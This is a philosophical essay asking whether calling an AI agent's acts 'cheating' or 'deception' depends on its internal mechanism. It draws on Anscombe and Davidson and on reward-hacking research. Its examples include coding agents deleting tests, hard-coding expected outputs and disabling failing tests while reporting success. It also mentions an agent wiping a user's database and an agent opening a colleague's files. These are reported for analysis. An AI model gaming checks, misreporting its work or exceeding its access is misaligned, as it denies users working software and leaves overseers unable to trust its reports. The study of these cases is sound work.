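# Describing What AI Systems Do: Intentions, Behaviour and Internal Mechanism

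## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

People describe what an AI system does in two ways. An intentional description explains the system's behaviour in terms of aims, beliefs, reasons or purposes. A mechanistic description sets out the system's internal parts and states and the causal steps by which they produce its behaviour. Philosophers of mind and action have long written about how the two fit together for human beings. The question is now a practical one about software, because programs write code, send messages and report on their own work in ordinary English. The dispute is over whether anyone can give true intentional descriptions of such programs without referring to what happens inside them.

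### The deleted test

A coding agent is a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) connected to tools that let it run commands and change files. Suppose a developer tells one to make a program pass its test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes that test, runs the remaining ones, and reports "all tests pass".

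*AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'* reports a similar case. Nam, a software developer, left an agent overnight to translate his library from one programming language into another. When he woke, every check was passing, but two-thirds of the core logic was missing and the test folder was 70% smaller.

What did the agent do? Several answers are available, roughly in order of how much they commit the speaker to:

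- It produced these tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes).
- It deleted a file.
- It made the suite pass.
- It cheated.
- It deceived the user.

Whether a system "deleted a file" depends on what happened on the disk, and whether it "made the suite pass" depends on what the test suite did afterwards. Whether it "cheated" depends on what the developer expected. Whether it "deceived" the developer depends on what the developer came to believe and, on most accounts, on something about the agent as well. None of these descriptions is mechanistic, and neither is the one about tokens, which concerns only the system's output.

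Engineers who have to count such episodes have written definitions that don't refer to mental states. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a work on rewards for coding agents, uses the category "test-oracle tampering" for any change to the tests, expected outputs or other material that decides whether code is correct. *FrogNano* (2026), on the training of a small coding agent, treats the two parts of the example separately. One detector flags a patch that deletes or weakens an assertion in a graded test, and another flags a final message that claims the tests pass when the visible record contains no passing run. The second detector would not flag Nam's agent, because the remaining tests did pass and so there was a passing run. Nam calls the report "technically true" and, a few lines later, a lie, and both descriptions seem defensible.

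### How text becomes a deed

A language model's weights are numbers set during training that stay fixed during ordinary use. Its activations are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, from a particular input, and they change as the text grows. The network uses them to compute a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, P(tokenₙ | token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁). A selection rule takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes this as a causal chain: token history, model state, token scores, token selection, next token.

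The weights come from two stages of training, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains for philosophers. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text and code so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. Post-training then prepares the network for use, through example conversations, human rankings of its answers and, increasingly, rewards for work that passes an automatic check. Rewards for passing a check are a likely source of deleted tests, because a model can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

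A model on its own can only emit tokens. To delete a file, it emits a command in an agreed format. An ordinary program wrapped around the model recognises the command, executes it, and adds the result to the token history, from which the model continues. The deletion is still real, just as a demolition is real when someone orders it by signing a form. The sentence "all tests pass" is also a string of tokens, and differs from the delete command mainly in that it goes to a human reader rather than the computer's command line.

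Saying that an agent "really" just predicted tokens commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. More mathematics would not help by itself. In an earlier work, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) point out that one could write an entire model as a single function and still not explain why it did what it did on a given occasion. A mechanistic explanation has to pick out components and show what changes when someone intervenes on them.

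Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a case very similar to the deleted test. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back in, and recorded the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion. Then they gave the model programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. In one task, the "desperate" pattern was weak at the first attempt, grew after each failure, peaked as the model's reasoning turned to a shortcut that would satisfy only the tests, and faded once the shortcut passed. Across a set of such tasks, shortcuts became more frequent when the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern and less frequent when they strengthened the "calm" pattern. In some runs, the shortcuts increased while the written reasoning stayed composed.

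The same behaviour can be described as "it cheated" or as something like "a pattern of activations that grows with each failed test made the shortcut more probable". Only the second description gives a cause. But it doesn't mention what the developer expected, and no further detail about the network would supply that. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, illustrates this with a workspace that contains an existing proof. Consulting the proof is fine if the user just wants the theorem established, but it is cheating if the user has set up a job interview, even though the files are the same. So facts about the inside of a system can't be sufficient to establish that it cheated. The example leaves open whether they are necessary.

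### Two senses of "intentional"

Philosophers, confusingly, use the word "intentional" in two senses. The first is defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* as the power of minds and mental states to be about, represent or stand for things, and the entry extends it to words and pictures. A belief that the test is failing is intentional in this sense, and so is the sentence "all tests pass". The second is the everyday sense, in which "intentional" means done on purpose. The state of mind involved is an intention, which has a special role in bringing about actions.

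"Intentional" can mean being about something or being done on purpose, and either can easily occur without the other. A clean-up script with a badly written file pattern might delete a test by accident and print a message about the tests that remain. The message would be about something, but nobody would have deleted the test on purpose. Intentional descriptions of an agent usually draw on both senses. For example, saying "it deleted the test to make the suite pass" attributes to the agent a purpose and a belief about what the deletion would achieve.

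A single act can also be intentional under one description and not under another, as Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson pointed out. Perhaps Nam's agent removed tests on purpose but did not intend to leave him with a broken library.

### Two readings of "without reference to mechanism"

On the weaker reading, a description does without mechanism if it doesn't mention any. This is clearly possible, since Nam called what happened cheating after looking at changed files, without seeing any weights or activations. If this were all anyone meant, the question would be settled.

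On the stronger reading, a description does without mechanism only if its truth doesn't depend on mechanism. A description that never mentions mechanism can still fail this test, as in Davidson's example of sunburn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. Someone can say "that's sunburn" without knowing anything about ultraviolet light or skin cells, but if a lamp had caused an identical-looking burn, the remark would be false. "Deceived" might work the same way, in that its meaning might include a condition on causes.

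There are three ways in which a description could depend on mechanism, and a good deal of argument about AI runs them together.

"It deceived the user" depends constitutively on mechanism if it can be true only when an internal state that registered the missing test helped produce the words "all tests pass". This requires more than some internal cause of the report, since everything an agent does has an internal cause. It implies that two agents could behave identically even though only one of them deceived its user.

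Evidential dependence is about what we can know. A trained reflex or a plan to keep the developer from knowing what happened could produce the same delete command and the same report, and a person reading the log may be unable to tell which it was without examining activations.

"It reported success because it wanted to hide the deletion" has explanatory dependence on mechanism if it explains the report only by standing in for some actual internal cause.

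The evidence for a description can be separate from what makes it true. A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, but a doctor can recognise sunburn from the strap marks without having seen the patient in the sun. Similarly, whether a test file is gone depends on what is on the disk, but if every log were lost, a stored record of the model's activations might be the best evidence left.

Given these distinctions, definitions that seem to conflict turn out to address different questions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard coding problems to contradict the written specification, told models to follow the specification, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 "cheated" in this sense on 76% of one set of tasks. This definition depends only on the outcome, so no fact about the model's internals could change that figure. NIST, the US standards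 agency, likewise counts as cheating in an evaluation whatever violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's own intent. That seems right when the question is whether a test score means anything.

Phan and colleagues define cheating as an *attempt* to violate expectations of honest work, so a failed attempt counts and merely stumbling on the answer file does not. "Attempt" implies intention, and they apply the word on the evidence of behaviour. In one of their transcripts, Claude Opus 5, after a run of rejected protein designs, wrote that it would search for a colleague's candidate files because they might be useful. It then produced a reasoning summary according to which it should not look at the colleague's submission, but opened the file in its next command. Phan and colleagues call the access deliberate. The transcript establishes that the agent opened the file, but it is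 less secure evidence that the access was deliberate, because the stated intentions conflict and the last one before the command was not to look.

The sharpest disagreement is over the word "deceived". Shkolnikov reports that Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. He thinks this definition is too coarse to explain why a model did what it did, and imagines a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether it trades on insider information, and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the machine trades and conceals the trade, though nothing in it selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. This is a convincing objection to judging from a single run, but a weaker one to judging from behaviour in general.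 Over a hundred runs, the machine would conceal about as often when it hadn't traded as when it had, which would reveal the coin flips.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give a better example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is visibly sceptical. Similarly, one could tell the coding agent that the developer will read every changed file, and see whether the deletions and the cheerful report continue. Smith and colleagues doubt that such tests will always be enough, because distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They think that, for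 current models, such claims are at best difficult to establish and at worst underdetermined, meaning that more than one answer would fit the evidence.

Some of the disagreement, though, is about how to define deception, which looking inside the model would not settle. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes deception as an attempt to mislead with *untrue* information. Nam's agent told him something true, so it did not deceive him under that definition. It may have deceived him under the definition used by Smith and colleagues, which requires only an attempt to cause a false belief.

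The answer will probably differ between descriptions on the list. For each one, it has to fix what the description means and say whether its truth, the evidence for it or its power to explain depends on what happens inside the system. The truth of "deleted a file" doesn't depend on the activations. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and aims the best rational reading of its conduct gives it, so they will deny that internal processes are part of what makes "deceived" true. Those who require an inner state with the right content will insist that they are.

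### What people do with the words

Words like "cheated" and "lied" need this much care because people choose products by them. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* suggested that businesses consider CheatBench's figures when choosing a model, and called Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 11%, the most trustworthy. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score on their benchmark means only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. By December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan had a tracker on which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the firm's warning that even small rates add up to frequent "dishonest actions". Calling a model dishonest is a judgement of its character, which a count of exploited loopholes may or may not support.

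How people describe a system's behaviour also affects how they try to correct it. After the deletions, Nam added a rule that tests were sacred. The next run left them alone but hard-coded the expected outputs for all 168 test cases. He forbade that, and the following run rebuilt the library on a rival product and edited the configuration so that the tests it couldn't pass no longer ran. He concluded that all three runs had the same motivation, to find the easiest way of looking as if the work was done. This is one man's anecdote, but his description covers the later failures that "deleted some tests" leaves out.

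METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly concludes that the problem was not a failure to understand what users wanted, since models disavow such strategies when asked. If so, clearer instructions should have limited effect, but the evidence is mixed. Zhong and colleagues used a strictly worded prompt to cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one set of problems, but only from 66% to 54% on a harder set.

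How people describe an AI system's behaviour can also affect the restrictions placed on it. Fortune (2025) reported that after Replit's coding agent wiped a user's database, the company began work on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without touching the code. The user, Jason Lemkin, said that all AIs "lie" and that he should have challenged what this one told him. Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry that claims that models scheme can influence government policy, and they want researchers to drop mentalistic language that the experiments don't warrant. Anthropic's researchers also see a danger that people who refuse all psychological vocabulary will miss behaviour that matters.

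The choice of word matters most when it changes the remedy. Smith and colleagues point out that flattery by chatbots, however harmful, shows up in ordinary behavioural tests, so developers can measure it and train it down. A model that deceives strategically, and can tell when it is being tested, might behave well for the test. If a model passed its tests out of habit, the developer can trust a later test for that habit, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that anything has changed if the model passed because of a plan that takes testing into account.

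## What makes an event an intentional action?

A coding agent can delete a test on purpose or by accident. Anscombe and Davidson, the two philosophers who did most to explain this difference, agreed on much but disagreed about whether an agent's reasons cause what it does. If they do, then anyone who says that an agent deleted a test *in order to* make the suite pass is making a claim about what happened inside the agent, even if they don't know how the agent works.

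### One action, many descriptions

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) starts from the fact that one action has many true descriptions. A man with a saw may, in a single action, be sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and producing a lot of sawdust. If he knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to Smith, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. An action is therefore intentional only under some description.

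Her test for which descriptions qualify is whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This would be circular if she stopped there, since "reason for acting" needs explaining as badly as "intentional" does. So, as Holton, in *Anscombe II*, explains, she began from the negative side and looked for cases in which the question gets no grip:

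- The person didn't know he was doing it ("I didn't know I was making a noise").
- He knows about it only by observation, as someone might know about the movements of his gut.
- He knows about it without observation but can't say in the same way what caused it, as with the jerk that people sometimes give when dropping off to sleep.

Anscombe also excludes some cases in which the person can say straight off what caused the movement. If someone knocks a cup off the table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped, the face explains the accident but isn't his reason for it. She calls this a mental cause. "He killed my father", given as an explanation of a killing, also refers to something in the past, but it is a reason because it explains the killing partly through the idea of harm done. "For no particular reason" is an acceptable answer too. The question "Why?" still applies,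 just as the question of how much money someone has in his pocket still applies when the answer is "none".

Anscombe's best-known example, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints, is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the man knows it. The people in the house are party chiefs engaged in exterminating the Jews. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, certain muscles contract, substances form in his nerve fibres, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Asking "Why?" picks out a few of the true descriptions of what he is doing and puts them in order. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the inhabitants. Each answer gives the intention with which he does the thing before it, and the last gives an intention for the whole series. He isn't contracting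 his muscles or producing substances in his nerve fibres intentionally under those descriptions, because he would say that he didn't know he was doing so.

Knowing about an effect doesn't make it intended. The man might say of the poison, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job." He knows he is poisoning the household, but if that is true, poisoning them is not part of his purpose. Anscombe concludes that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. She also asks whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying so. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, notes that she scorned the idea that a deliberate inner act of "intending" could settle what someone intends.

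Anscombe concludes that calling an action intentional doesn't mention an extra feature it had when it was performed. Such a feature would belong to the action however anyone described it, as the speed of a saw does, but sawing can be intentional under one description and not under another. She writes that the word "intentional" relates to "a form of description of events". Descriptions such as "building a house" or "writing on the blackboard" already have this form, because they make sense only when applied to creatures about whom one can ask "Why?" in her sense. She allows that animals have intentions too, so the creature need not answer the question.

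Therefore, no examination of the man's nerves, however close, would reveal what makes his pumping intentional. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, argues that many later philosophers misread Anscombe's book as the first draft of a theory of action, when she meant to describe how people use a concept. On that reading, it is a mistake even to ask Anscombe what extra ingredient makes an action intentional.

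Anscombe wants the study of intention to begin with what a person physically does, and she points out that people can usually tell what others intend just by watching them. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, objects that this is only a point about evidence and doesn't show that intentions lack an inner nature. Speaks suspects that Anscombe had in mind the better argument that nobody can explain what it is to intend something without first explaining what it is to do something intentionally.

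### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thinks that people know what they are doing on purpose without having to observe it. She compares this to how people know the position of their limbs. Someone with a bent knee can usually say that it is bent without working this out from a tingle in the knee. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* (Teichman, 2022) traces the idea to Wittgenstein, for whom "knowing" in such a case meant something like being able to say. Anscombe still calls it knowledge, because the person can be wrong.

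Anscombe calls people's knowledge of their own intentional actions *practical knowledge*. She illustrates it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he did. Borrowing from Aquinas, she describes practical knowledge as the cause of what it understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it is at least a formal cause. The agent's grasp of what she is doing determines what action it is, and so sets the standard for getting it right. Scholars still dispute whether Anscombe thought that the knowledge also brings the action about.

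This is probably too strong a requirement for intentional action. A man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may not know whether he is succeeding until he checks, but if all ten come out, he has made them intentionally. Speaks accepts a weaker principle from Kieran Setiya, that whoever acts intentionally is doing *something* he believes he is doing. Self-deception is harder to accommodate. People can act for a reason and be wrong about which reason it was, and Speaks sees no way to reconcile this with an account that requires agents to know why they act. He also doubts that knowing what one is doing is what makes an action intentional. If I can say without looking that I am walking to the refrigerator, that seems to be because I am doing it intentionally.

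Practical knowledge requires more than the right bodily movements, since two men could work a pump in the same way when only one of them knows what he is doing. Anscombe explains this knowledge by what the whole person can say and what he would treat as a mistake, and doesn't identify it with a state of some part of him. Any internal mechanism that gave him these abilities would therefore be enough.

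### The reason why

Davidson accepted that actions are intentional only under descriptions. In an example from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the 1963 paper that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly warns a prowler that somebody is at home. He holds that this is one action with four descriptions, and that he did not warn the prowler intentionally. Hornsby prefers to say that someone who flips a switch and turns on a light has done two different things in a single action. This difference in counting doesn't seem to matter for the question of mechanism.

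What Davidson added was an account of the reason for which someone acts. He called it the primary reason, and it has two parts. For an action A under a description d, the agent must have

1. a pro-attitude (some kind of favourable attitude) towards actions that have a certain property, and
2. a belief that A, under the description d, has that property.

He wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would provide it. Davidson uses "pro-attitude" broadly, to cover moral principles, lifelong tastes and passing urges, including an urge to drink a can of paint, even if the person never thinks the urge worth satisfying. Because the definition includes the description d, Davidson can agree with Anscombe that the same event is intentional under the description "flipping a switch" and unintentional under the description "warning a prowler".

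The next claim is that the primary reason causes the action, which Anscombe and others influenced by Wittgenstein had rejected. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause. They thought that a reason explains an action by making sense of it. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we see his movement as part of a familiar practice, and on this view that is enough to explain it.

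Davidson replies that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and knows he can get both at Gus the Barber's. Either want, with the matching belief, would make sense of his going there, but suppose he went *because* he wanted a haircut. Since the trip fits both reasons, describing that fit in more detail won't show which one he acted on. Davidson thinks the only good account of this "because" is the ordinary causal one: Larry's wish for a haircut caused him to go, and his wish for cream soda didn't. Philosophers now use the term "Davidson's Challenge" for the demand that anyone who rejects this account explain the difference another way.

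The philosopher A. I. Melden had objected that causes must be logically distinct from their effects, whereas wanting to signal is logically connected to signalling intentionally. Davidson answered that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, so they don't prevent one event from causing another. For example, "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but some event still caused the fire.

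### Causes without mental laws

A harder objection came from the idea that causes require laws. If wanting light causes people to flip switches, there ought to be a law to that effect, and there isn't one. People often want light and stay in their chairs. The usual response was that psychologists might refine rough generalisations about wants and actions until they became exact. Davidson thought that this would never happen, and in "Mental Events" (1970) he set out three principles that he accepted and that seem to contradict one another:

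- Mental events cause physical events and physical events cause mental ones. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, then perceptions, calculations and decisions played a part in sinking it.
- Where one event causes another, some strict law covers the two.
- There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

His solution depends on the same distinction between events and descriptions. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law covers events only under the right kind of description. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law relating events on page 5 to events on page 13, and a strict law relating hurricanes to catastrophes is hardly more likely. The strict laws will be about quantities such as pressure and temperature. Similarly, Davidson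 argues, if a want causes an action, some strict law covers the pair under physical descriptions. The want must therefore have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. He called this position *anomalous monism*, "monism" because mental events are physical events and "anomalous" because no strict laws connect them under their mental descriptions. His reasons for ruling out such laws concern the standards of rationality that guide anyone working out what another person believes.

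The causal theory therefore does involve mechanism, but only to a limited extent. On Davidson's view, "Larry went because he wanted a haircut" is true only if a state of Larry's caused him to go, which is constitutive dependence on an inner cause. But the sentence doesn't specify what sort of inner cause it was, and we can know that it is true without knowing the physical details. Davidson points out that someone can be certain that a rock broke a window without being able to state any law about which blows break which windows.

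For a language model, someone could in principle write out the exact description that Davidson only supposes to exist in the human case. It would consist of the weights, the token history, the arithmetic and the odds for the random draw. (He says his reasoning doesn't really need the laws to be deterministic.) If he is right, that description would include whatever caused the model to delete a test, but no strict law would connect patterns of activations with wanting a suite to pass. He thinks rough generalisations can still be good evidence of a causal connection, so Anthropic's finding that strengthening the "desperate" pattern made shortcuts more frequent is consistent with his view.

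Many philosophers think the problems with Davidson's causal account of action outweigh its benefits. Alvarez sets out the dilemma in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*. Events in the nervous system already cause bodily movements. If reasons are separate from these events, then every action has two sets of causes, which few people believe. If reasons are the same events, it is hard to see what we add by calling them reasons. Davidson denied that this was a problem because, on his view, the want and the physical event are one event, so they can't compete as causes. This protects the claim that the want was a cause, but I don't think it fully explains why mentioning the want helps us understand the movement when the physical description would account for it on its own.

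### The climber's grip

Davidson himself found the most famous difficulty for the causal theory. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he believes that he would be if he let go. This want and belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens and the other man falls. Together they favour letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he doesn't let go intentionally, and he may not have done anything at all.

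Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In some cases the deviance lies outside the agent, as when a gunman misses his victim but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Requiring events to roughly follow the agent's plan seems promising for such cases, since the gunman didn't plan the stampede. The climber's case is harder because the deviance lies between his thoughts and the movement of his hand. Reasons have to cause actions in the right way, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what the right way is. It doesn't help to add that the climber's want and belief first made him want to loosen his hold, because that further want might also have loosened it by unnerving him.

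The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to rule out cases like the climber's. Alfred Mele suggested that an intention must be the *proximate* cause of the movement, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. Harry Frankfurt thought the mistake was to look at what happens before an action rather than during it, and that in genuine action the agent *guides* the movement as it unfolds. Others require the movement to be *sensitive* to circumstances. A man letting go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope were sticky, and wouldn't bother if he noticed a safety latch still fastening it to his hips. The frightened climber's hand would open regardless. More recent proposals draw on psychology and locate the failure in attention or in the fine control of movement.

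Some of these conditions plainly refer to inner workings. For example, we can't tell whether anything came between an intention and a movement without knowing something about what happened in between. Sensitivity looks more promising for anyone who wants to leave mechanism out, because we can change the rope and watch what the climber does.

But I doubt sensitivity is enough. Suppose the climber has decided to let go on the count of three. If the rope were sticky he would pull harder, and if he noticed a latch he would unfasten it. At the count of two his nerve fails and his hand flies open. He is as sensitive to reasons as we could require, but he doesn't let go on purpose, because the process that is sensitive to reasons isn't the one that opens his hand. To exclude this case, we have to say which process operated. An onlooker might be able to tell from the timing and the trembling, but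 these would only be evidence of which process it was.

That is a very abstract claim about what happened inside the climber. It requires that his hand was moved by the process that responds to his reasons, and it could equally be true of a creature without nerves and muscles that had such a process. Causation "in the right way" therefore seems to depend on facts about inner workings, but not on any particular kind of inner workings. Not everyone accepts even this, and there is no agreed solution to the problem.

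Anscombe's account offers a quicker explanation of why Davidson's climber doesn't let go intentionally. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, points out that the climber has no practical knowledge of letting go, since he finds out that his hand has opened. Asked why he let go, he would say that the thought had made him shake, which is like saying that the face at the window made him jump. Hunter believes that Davidson also required agents to be aware of what they are doing, and is puzzled that Davidson never used this requirement to answer his own example.

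However, awareness alone can't make an event an intentional action. Speaks describes a dizzy person who knows, without looking, that she is falling and that dizziness is the cause, but she isn't falling on purpose. Anscombe can reply that dizziness is the wrong sort of answer to "Why?" This is surely correct, but the reply relies on the difference between a reason and a mere cause without explaining it.

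### Purposes without causes

Some philosophers conclude from this that Davidson's causal approach is mistaken. Scott Sehon, George Wilson and others hold that when we explain an action by its purpose, we aren't naming a cause. "She went to the kitchen to get a drink" gives the goal towards which she was directing her behaviour. Sehon takes the problem of deviant causal chains as a sign that explanation by purposes will never reduce to explanation by causes.

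Deviant causal chains are a weaker objection to the causal theory of action than they seem. Davidson didn't claim he could define intentional action in causal terms, and by 1973 he thought that nobody could. Someone can hold that reasons explain actions only if they cause them, and still admit that nobody can say, without using words like "intention", which causes qualify.

Non-causalists must also answer Davidson's Challenge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an answer from Guido Löhrer and Sehon. Mary eats some asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would still have eaten it if it were bland, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. On this view, these facts about what she would have done hold because of the purposive structure of her action, not because one mental state caused her to act and another didn't.

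This works well in simple cases but has trouble when the agent has a second reason that would have led to the same act. Suppose that Mary ate the asparagus for her health, but that if it had been unhealthy she would have thought about the taste and eaten it anyway. Health was then her reason, even though she would have eaten the asparagus without it. Löhrer and Sehon could look at finer differences. For example, someone who eats for pleasure sends back an overcooked plate, while someone who eats for her health may not. That would often help, but one could imagine a second motive that would have produced exactly the same meal. The causalist can then say that one motive was operating and the other was not, but it is not clear what the non-causalist can say.

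Another question is what makes it true that Mary would have behaved in one way and not another. A non-causalist can say that the facts about her purposes are basic and need no further explanation. This is at least a defensible view of a person. It is harder to defend for a computer program, since a change in circumstances can alter what the program does only by altering some step in the computation. Sehon can accept that these steps exist but say that a purpose isn't one of them, and that people who cite a purpose are answering a different question from engineers who trace the steps. But if the program had two purposes available and acted on only one, I find it hard to see what could make it true that it acted on that one, other than something in those steps.

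### Back to the deleted test

Asking Anscombe's "Why?" about the coding agent produces a series of answers much like the one for the man at the pump: it issued the command in order to delete the test, deleted the test to make the suite pass, and made the suite pass to get the work accepted. The developer can propose these answers herself, as she would for an animal, and Anscombe's book suggests a way to check them. Nobody can claim to be doing one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that it won't achieve it. So the developer could set the test suite to count a missing test as a failure, tell the agent, and see whether the deletions stop. If they continue, "to make the suite pass" was probably the wrong answer.

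Deleting the test also leaves the developer with no check on part of her program. An agent might have every indication that this will happen without aiming at it, like the man who is only doing his job. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), which examines whether simple artificial agents can have intentions in the legal sense, quotes a helpful criterion, that agents intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. The deletion would have served the agent's purpose just as well if the developer had kept a spare copy of the test and so lost nothing, but not if the suite had still failed.

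It is less clear what would count as practical knowledge here. The example of the shopping list carries over quite well, although a model sees its earlier commands in the token history and so might seem to know what it has done only by reading about it. An agent that sets out to delete one file and learns that it has deleted another can treat this as a mistake in what it did and restore the file, rather than revise its account of what it was trying to do. Whether a model's answers to "Why did you do that?" deserve the trust we give to people's answers is a separate question.

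For Davidson, the deletion was intentional if the agent favoured getting the suite to pass, believed that deleting the test would do it, and deleted the test because of that attitude and belief. Suppose that the failing test was also out of date, and that the agent's working notes mention both facts. Either fact could have been its reason for deleting the test. If the agent acted because the test was out of date, it was tidying up, but if it acted because the test was failing, the developer has reason to worry. She could run the agent on outdated tests that pass and on valid tests that fail to find out which fact usually makes the difference, but she still couldn't be certain which one made the difference that night.

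All this assumes that the agent has wants and beliefs. The work on legal intent uses a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff that is close to Davidson's: the agent wants an outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. It allows that an agent trained by rewards might count as wanting whatever the rewards were for. It expresses more doubt about whether "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without learning to predict what their actions will lead to, have beliefs. Inferring wants from rewards also seems too hasty for a language model in ordinary use, which may no longer be receiving any rewards.

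Now suppose the deletion results from a formatting fault. The agent tries to remove a folder of old files called "tests old" but leaves out the quotation marks around the name. The command line treats the name as two, "tests" and "old", and deletes the folder of current tests. Anscombe and Davidson would agree that the agent, like the man who warned the prowler, performed one action, which was intentional as clearing out old files and unintentional as deleting the tests.

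A different formatting fault produces a case like that of Davidson's climber. The agent writes in its notes that it wants the test suite to pass, that deleting the failing test would achieve this, and what the command would be, but that it had better ask the developer first. The program around the model wrongly treats the command in the notes as a real one and runs it. If the notes express a want and a belief, then these caused the deletion and also gave the agent a reason for it. But the agent did not delete the test intentionally, since it was about to ask. It learns what has happened when the tool reports that the file is gone. The developer can discover all of this without examining the network, because the fault is in the surrounding program's code.

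Something similar could happen inside the network, where it would be much harder to find. A model that has written "delete" several times while considering deletion might become more likely to issue a delete command simply because the word is in its recent text. Since the program may draw tokens at random, a single unlikely draw would be enough to produce the command. The log would show an agent that thought about deleting the test and then deleted it. If the agent generally came to delete things this way, the developer could find out by changing what deletion achieves and seeing that the agent's behaviour stayed the same. But if the agent usually deletes tests for a reason, and this happened only once, she would infer the wrong explanation from its general habits. She would need to know which process produced the command on that occasion.

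## Is a pattern in behaviour enough for beliefs and desires?

Anscombe's question "Why?" and Davidson's primary reasons apply only to things that have aims and beliefs. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that if we can reliably predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, then it really has the beliefs and desires that make the predictions work. We don't have to find them inside the system first. Many people assume instead that beliefs and desires are states inside whatever has them. On that view, a coding agent wanted its tests to pass only if something inside it was that want.

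### Three ways to predict

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* relies on its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook expects a forgotten pot to burn. The *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will work as designed, so people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, they have to go back to the physics.) The *intentional stance* goes like this:

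1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act on those wants in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett fills in the middle steps with rules of thumb. People mostly believe the truths that matter to them and that their experience has made available, so an interpreter starts by attributing those beliefs. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as being misinformed by someone who seemed honest. For desires, the interpreter starts with food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for the means to get them. She assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the standard when she has to.

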